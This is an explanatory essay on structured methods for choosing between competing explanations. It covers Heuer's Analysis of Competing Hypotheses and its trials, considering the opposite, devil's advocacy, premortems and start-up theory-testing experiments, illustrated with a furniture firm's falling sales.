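The chance that supply failures played a part is now 82% (48% + 34%), up from 72% when the managers considered only two stories. The chance that the competitor's price played a part rises much more, from 28% to 52%. If the managers had assumed that only one story could be right, they would have concluded that the price probably didn't matter, when it was slightly more likely than not to have cost them some customers.

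They should fix the deliveries first and keep investigating the price. The size of the fall in each region would help show how much each cause contributed. If sales had fallen by 20% where the competitor sells and by 12% in the north, the late deliveries might account for about 12 points and the price for the other 8.

Chamberlin warned against overusing this method, because people who respond to every small piece of evidence may keep changing course. He thought that sticking to a worse policy can bring better results than wavering between better ones. He recommended the method mainly for inquiries that come before an undertaking, and thought that quick decisions with some error were often better than precise decisions that came late. At the furniture firm, hiring back two warehouse workers is cheap and easy to reverse, so an 82% chance is more than enough to act on. A permanent price cut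 would justify more investigation.

### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations without reliable figures. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a procedure for them called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). He wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) for working analysts, and Niemoczynski says in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025) that Heuer's work is still widely influential.

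Heuer thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect, find that the evidence fits it, and stop. They don't notice that the same evidence fits other answers. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps to prevent this:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, with help from people who have different points of view.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
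3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Take one explanation at a time and try to reject it.
6. Check how the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
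7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones you think are wrong.
8. Say what future events would suggest that things are taking a different course.

Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness it is. In the furniture firm's table, the fall in sales is the fever:

| Evidence | Competitor's price | Late deliveries | Dated range |
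|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell in the spring | + | + | + |
| Sales fell equally in the north | − | + | + |
| The fall was sudden | + | + | − |
| Customers whose desks came on time kept ordering | − | + | − |

The managers would delete the first row at step 4 and count the minuses at step 5. Heuer's rule is that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. He gave pluses much less weight, because anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable explanation. Late deliveries have no minuses, so by his rule they are probably the most likely explanation.

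Heuer used India's 1998 nuclear tests to illustrate what the method could have achieved. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and would have realised that they should then expect little evidence. His point about missing evidence is good, but he chose the example already knowing that India had tested. Analysts who applied the same reasoning to every country would also have worried about many tests that never happened.

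### What is wrong with counting minuses

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress required American agencies to use such structured techniques. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) criticize agencies for adopting ACH without properly testing it and object to its central rule.

In the version that agencies now teach, analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for the first explanation, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the second. The second wins because its total is −1 rather than −2, although almost nothing supports it. If the first four pieces of evidence were independent and each was just twice as probable under the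 first explanation as under the second, together they would favour the first by 16 to 1. The fifth would have to favour the second by more than 16 to 1 to outweigh them.

They suspect the rule comes from a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But most explanations in business and intelligence are more like "the competitor's price cost us most of our customers", which can still be true if one customer left because their desk arrived late.

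The method also has no step for base rates. If firms like this one usually lose very few customers to price cuts, that should make the price story less likely before anyone fills in the table.

Heuer anticipated some of these problems. He called the count of minuses a rough ranking and told analysts to overrule the table if it disagreed with their considered judgment. He also suggested that they could write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. The managers' calculation about the north uses those probabilities. An analyst who multiplied these probabilities instead of counting minuses, and started from base rates, would avoid the worst problems but would no longer be following the rule that agencies teach.

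### The trials

The earliest result came from Robert Folker of the US Air Force, who compared ACH with less formal approaches. The method helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) described his finding as a significant advantage for ACH, but researchers who looked at the results more closely called them mixed.

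Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An earlier report with the same title, by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), gives the details of the experiment. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of them using ACH, judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from friction, and a device planted by the gun captain. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and stated their confidence in each explanation after every round.

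The researchers then checked whether people rated new evidence more favourably for an explanation if they already believed it. They measured this as a correlation, where 0 means no such bias:

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No experience of intelligence analysis | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience of intelligence analysis | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Only the difference among inexperienced people was statistically significant. It was large but came from seven people who used the method and five who didn't. The researchers also treated repeated ratings by the same people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experiment can't show whether ACH leads people to the right answer, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

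### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work in their own way. The analysts were given a problem with a correct answer, in which a government has captured a man from an imaginary region with four tribes, the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). They had 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

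Combining all this information gives a 46% chance that the man is Conda, 31% that he is Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. On the 12 facts alone, he fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but the Conda are far more likely overall because their base rate is six times as high.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
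| Considered which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The analysts trained in ACH were more thorough in some ways, but most of them ignored the base rates, and only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, which is more sensible than the rule. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

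Mandel and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment, examined the probabilities that the analysts gave for the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Both differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH does harm.

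Analysts using ACH were much better at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for analysts working in their own way. But this didn't make their answers any better. Among analysts working in their own way, those who rated the facts well also gave more accurate probabilities, while among those using ACH the two skills were almost unrelated. It looks as if going through the table row by row helped ACH users see which facts mattered, but they lost that benefit when they combined the rows.

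### Later trials and the defenders' reply

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. One group learned about ACH and the other received general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they used its table.

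Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested 227 people with evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to what analysts face. Participants who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of participants who didn't. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Whitesmith (2019), who tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, using a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH didn't significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. But the experiment was small and had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

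A later review of six experiments concluded that the method as a whole brings little or no benefit and may make judgments worse. The review advised intelligence organisations to stop requiring the method, but accepted that parts of it might help.

Defenders can reply that Heuer said ACH improves the odds of a correct answer but doesn't guarantee one. He also said that it leaves a record of how analysts reached a conclusion and shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. Two managers who fill in the same table differently can trace their disagreement to, say, whether northern customers knew about the competitor's price. The trials didn't measure this benefit, and most participants worked alone, whereas Heuer wanted analysts with different backgrounds to think of explanations together. Critics cite one group experiment, which found bias in all nine groups of three students. But every group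 used ACH, so the experiment couldn't show whether the bias would have been worse without it.

Another defence is that professional analysts already think in roughly this way. A reader who annotated the review on the website Hypothesis suggests that Heuer's work may have already reduced confirmation bias in the profession. There is also some evidence that analysts have less of this bias to begin with. In a later test of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each explanation without being told to. In the tribes experiment, 16 of the 25 analysts who could choose their own method drew up a table, so the two groups differed less than you would expect from their labels. If this explains the disappointing results, ACH might still help managers who have never compared explanations systematically. The large effect among Lehner and colleagues' inexperienced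 participants fits this idea, but the law students' results don't.

Dhami and colleagues reject the complaint that their problem was too tidy. Real analysts face missing facts, lies and deadlines, but the researchers see no reason why a method that doesn't help with an easy problem should help with a harder one. This is a strong reply on judging evidence, but the researchers told the analysts what the four possible tribes were. At the furniture firm, the hardest part was thinking of the late deliveries at all, and a trial that supplies the explanations can't show whether ACH helps with that.

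Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they took 5 points off each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Tetlock's Canadian example showed that such adjustments can mislead when a list contains more ways for one outcome to happen than another, but this list had one entry for each tribe. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points.

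Some of that improvement came only from extreme answers cancelling out, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers didn't do. Most of the reduction in error came from combining two or three people's answers. A firm could get much of the benefit by having three managers fill in the probabilities separately and averaging them before anyone argues about the result.

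## Arguing the other side, imagining failure and setting tests in advance

Few teams will fill in a table of probabilities before every decision. Four simpler methods each add a step that people tend to skip: explaining how they could be wrong, hearing from an opponent, imagining that the plan has failed, and deciding in advance what result would change their minds. Researchers have tested the first three mostly on students and the last on hundreds of start-ups, following some of the founders for about five years.

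### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Someone who considers the opposite might ask, "Would I have trusted this study if it had come out the other way?" In one of their two experiments, people judged new evidence on a social issue. In the other, they checked an impression of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair as possible. This makes sense if biased people already think they are being fair, because asking them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do.

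Thinking of reasons helps only if they count against the favoured answer. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People judged their chances of being right more accurately after writing down a reason why their answer might be wrong, but writing down a reason in its favour didn't help.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether the alternative has to be the exact opposite. They relied on the known effect that explaining how something could happen makes people think it more likely. In their third study, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos could win it, and some of these also explained how another team could. All the fans estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

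| What the fans explained first | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the estimate of the team's chances by 23 points. Also explaining a win by another team removed most or all of that increase, except when the other team was the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to come last. A manager who compares a favourite story with an implausible alternative may therefore get no benefit.

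In another of their studies, people who explained how a football team could win narrowly, and then how it could win easily, were no longer biased towards that team, even though both explanations had it winning. Hirt and Markman think a second plausible explanation makes people realise that the outcome is hard to predict, so they start thinking of further possibilities themselves.

However, the exercise only returned people to the estimates they would have made without it, and those weren't necessarily good. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, although they ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they gave the Phillies the same chance, that left only 8% for the other five teams.

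Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people who knew how an event had turned out to list ways it could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it so hard that they saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. People seem to reason that if alternatives are hard to think of, there can't be many. Two plausible alternatives are therefore probably better than ten. A short list also reduces the risk, seen in Tetlock's scenario exercises, that people will assign some probability to every extra possibility.

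Arguing the other side can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it. The method can also help people explain the past. Roese and Vohs (2012) write that hindsight makes people fix on a single cause, and that considering other causes can reduce this.

People may forget these methods when nobody reminds them. Sellier and colleagues (2019) trained students to resist confirmation bias and later observed how they handled a business case. The trained students made better decisions, apparently because they did less to confirm what they already thought. The case was still a classroom exercise, but it provides better evidence than a test taken immediately after the training.

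### Appointing an opponent

People can also have someone else argue the opposing case. In *devil's advocacy*, one person attacks the plan but need not offer another. In *dialectical inquiry*, the opponent builds a rival plan from contrary assumptions, and the group debates the two. If the furniture firm's sales director proposes a price cut, a devil's advocate might ask how anyone knows that customers left because of the price. In a dialectical inquiry, another manager would assume that customers care more about punctual delivery, and propose keeping the price and hiring warehouse staff.

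Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises earlier research in which both methods usually did better than simply accepting an expert's recommendation. Schwenk combined the results of many experiments in 1990 and concluded, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used groups of students with no leader, while most of the case studies followed practising managers, who may be able to construct a serious rival plan when students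 can't. But case studies usually can't show how the same managers would have decided without the method. The experiments are therefore better evidence that opposition helps, though they can't show how it works when the group is challenging its boss's plan.

A deeper problem is that everyone knows the devil's advocate is playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared role-played and sincere dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in Spirituality & Health, suggests that role-play is popular anyway because people want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

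Sincere disagreement may also help because it brings in information. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion than when they had agreed. At the furniture firm, the warehouse manager who believes the delivery story knows which orders were late, while a colleague assigned to argue for it might not. So a team should look for a real dissenter first, but if nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate is still better than no opposition.

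### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The leader might say, "It's a year from now. We cut our prices and it was a disaster." Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then they take turns reading them out and look for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone has been asked to explain the failure, a junior employee who would hesitate to call the managing director's plan a mistake can point out a weakness in it.

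In experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people explained events that had happened or might happen, and they gave more reasons when they treated an event as certain. The researchers didn't test whether those reasons were correct, so the experiments don't show that people forecast better. Supporters of this kind of exercise often say it makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a claim that goes back to these experiments.

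In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 participants assessed a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

This would be an improvement if they had been overconfident, as planners often are. But Hirt and Markman's baseball fans thought an Expos win more likely just because they had explained one. Explaining a failure should likewise make it seem more likely, so a premortem might reduce people's confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one. To find out whether premortems improve forecasts, researchers would have to run them on many plans and see which plans failed.

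Until then, teams have more reason to use premortems to find weaknesses than to estimate the chance of failure. If someone at the furniture firm says the competitor might match the price cut within a week, the managers can look up how it responded last time. That check is useful even if the discussion has made them too gloomy about the plan as a whole.

### Deciding in advance what would count against a story

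People can interpret almost any result as encouraging if they decide what it means after seeing it. Suppose the furniture firm offers 20 former customers guaranteed delivery dates at the old price. The managers think each customer has a 40% chance of ordering again if late deliveries drove them away, but only a 10% chance if the competitor's price did. Before making the offer, they agree that five or more orders will count in favour of the delivery story and fewer will count against it.

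If customers decide independently, the chance of getting exactly *k* orders is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where *p* is each customer's chance of ordering and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* customers out of 20. Adding this up for five orders or more gives 95% if the delivery story is true and 4% if the price story is true. The test will therefore usually give the right answer.

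Now suppose three customers order. That result is about 15 times as probable under the price story as under the delivery story. Without an agreed threshold, the warehouse manager could still say, "Three of them came back, so deliveries clearly matter." The managers might not notice that the result favors the price story if they hadn't written down what each story predicted.

### Start-up founders who learned to test their stories

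A group of researchers, mostly in Italy, has tested whether founders who learn to do this make better decisions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports their first trial, with 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines that trial with three more, for a total of 759 firms. One of the three, in London, also included more established small businesses.

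In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two versions of a free course. Both versions covered the same tools, such as interviews, surveys and the business model canvas, which is a one-page summary of a business. Every instructor taught both versions, and the researchers kept the two groups apart so that they couldn't share what they had learned.

Founders in the ordinary version could use the tools however they liked. The others learned to start with a theory of why customers would want the product, derive predictions from it and use the tools to test them. In one of these programmes, they also learned to set clear thresholds for deciding whether a prediction had held up, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects research on business support.

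For example, a London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers don't understand technology and only want to solve a particular problem. He predicted that memory cards would sell better if he advertised them as solutions for specific devices. He tried this with some of the cards, and they sold much better than the rest.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. The table shows how the firms that learned to test theories differed from the others:

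| Trial | Firms | Share that closed the project | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points higher | €10,799 higher |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points higher | €1,517 higher |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points higher | €3,254 higher |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points higher | €12,228 higher |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points higher | €6,999 higher |

The effect on whether founders closed their projects is the most convincing. It is in the same direction in every trial, and a combined difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Founders who learned to test theories also closed their projects almost three weeks earlier on average.

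Learning to test theories also affected how many times founders made a "radical pivot", which the researchers defined as a major change to what a firm offered or to whom. It raised the chance of exactly one pivot by 8.3 percentage points and reduced the chance of more than two by 3.7 points. The first trial had found that founders who learned this pivoted more often overall, but the later trials didn't confirm it.

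The revenue result is encouraging but much less certain than the effect on closing. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned almost €1.5 million. If that firm was among those that learned to test theories, it alone would account for more than half of the €6,999 difference. Revenues varied so widely that chance alone would produce a difference of €7,000 or more between two groups of this size about a quarter of the time. Camuffo and colleagues put the probability at 3%, using a method that treats firms in the same class as related.

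Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a rule. A founder pursues an idea if its chance of success seems to be above some minimum. Otherwise the founder switches to another idea that seems likely to exceed the minimum, or gives up if there isn't one. If the current idea has a 35% chance and the next best has 32%, a founder with a minimum of 30% will carry on, but one with a minimum of 40% will give up. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the course made founders more doubtful, which raised their minimum. They also suggest that it helped founders rank their ideas, so founders tried the best alternative first and had less reason to keep switching. This explanation fits the results, but it was developed after the results were known.

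There are other reasons to be cautious about these trials. Camuffo and colleagues say all four were pre-registered, but the registry entry for the first, *A Scientific Approach to Decision-Making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina, 2020), is dated four years after the trial began. FORRT's index of replications, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, lists only one replication of the first trial, the 2024 study by much the same team. Because the founders learned several habits together, the trials can't show how much of the effect came from setting tests in advance.

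### Whether testing a story destroys the will to act

Founders need conviction to keep going, and these results could mean the course led them to abandon good ideas. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) investigated this in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, using the 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. After 66 weeks, 45% of those who had learned to test theories had closed their projects, compared with 32% of the others.

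If the course had made founders too critical, they should have abandoned better projects than the other group did. Coali and colleagues compared the abandoned projects by whether they had attracted outside funding and by how independent experts had rated them at the start. They found no significant difference in funding, and the experts had not rated the more sceptical founders' abandoned projects significantly higher. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only 9% of all the projects attracted outside funding, so the funding comparison could easily miss a real difference.

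The founders' expectations are more informative. Those who had learned to test theories began lowering their estimates of their projects' value within eight weeks, while the others' estimates hardly changed until later. Among founders who eventually gave up, those who had learned to test theories also began to expect it earlier.

The researchers contacted the founders again about five years after the course. By then, the other group had closed more of its projects, so it seems that many of the projects closed early would have closed later anyway. The founders who had learned to test theories had turned a larger share of their projects into new businesses and come up with more new ideas. The figures on new ideas cover only 282 of the 382 founders, and those who replied may have been the more active ones.

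In these trials, testing made founders less attached to a particular project but no less willing to start things. Each founder still had to write down a story before testing it. Coali and colleagues cite a trial in which this approach led to better short-term results than gathering evidence alone, so the story itself may be useful because founders can use it to decide what to look for.

The results may not apply to every organisation. Start-ups can change direction cheaply, and a founder who gives up can try something else. A company halfway through building a factory has fewer options, and doubts might discourage its managers without giving them anything useful to do. Even among small firms, the benefits vary. Novelli and Spina (2021) studied 259 British firms that took a 21-hour course, and according to Coali and colleagues, the effect on performance depended on how clearly a firm had already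 defined its strategy. Spina (2025), in *Rapid or Right?*, advises founders to match how they make decisions to their firm's stage of development.

In a 2020 online trial in Italy, described in a thesis by Messinese, founders who tested theories again gave up more often and earlier than founders using an approach that relies less on prediction. Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in *What Happens When Entrepreneurs Think Like Scientists*, reports on a paper about 132 start-ups over 64 weeks. Founders who learned the theory-testing approach recruited more people with management and industry experience, while others relied mainly on technical co-founders or personal connections. If these are the same 132 firms as in the Turin trial, the paper adds a new outcome but not an independent test.

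### A procedure for a team that must decide soon

A team could combine these methods in an afternoon. People should record their own views before anyone influences them, and should estimate the overall chance of success before they imagine failure in detail.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone privately writes down the main cause of the problem and the chance that the proposed plan will work. Average the chances. | **Trial support.** Averaging made intelligence analysts' probabilities more accurate. |
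| 2. Write the favoured story in two sentences, including what it predicts. | **Partial trial support.** This was part of the start-up course, but nobody tested it separately. |
| 3. Explain one or two plausible rivals, including the possibility that several causes acted together. | **Trial support** for reducing bias. Including joint causes rests on argument. |
| 4. Ask someone who believes a rival to argue for it. If nobody does, appoint a devil's advocate. | **Trial support,** mostly from students. |
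| 5. Spend ten minutes on a premortem. Fix the weaknesses it reveals, but change the estimate from step 1 only if someone has learned a new fact. | **Trial support** for producing more reasons. The rule about the estimate rests on argument. |
| 6. Choose a test on which the stories disagree. Write down the threshold, the date and what the team will do after each result. | **Partial trial support** from the start-up course. |
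| 7. Meanwhile, take the action that is easiest to reverse. | **Argument only.** |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. A team with only half an hour could do steps 1, 3 and 6, which would at least give it a forecast, a rival explanation and a date for checking them. At the furniture firm, the managers might hire two temporary warehouse workers on Monday, offer 20 former customers guaranteed delivery dates, and decide whether to cut prices after counting the orders at the end of the month.
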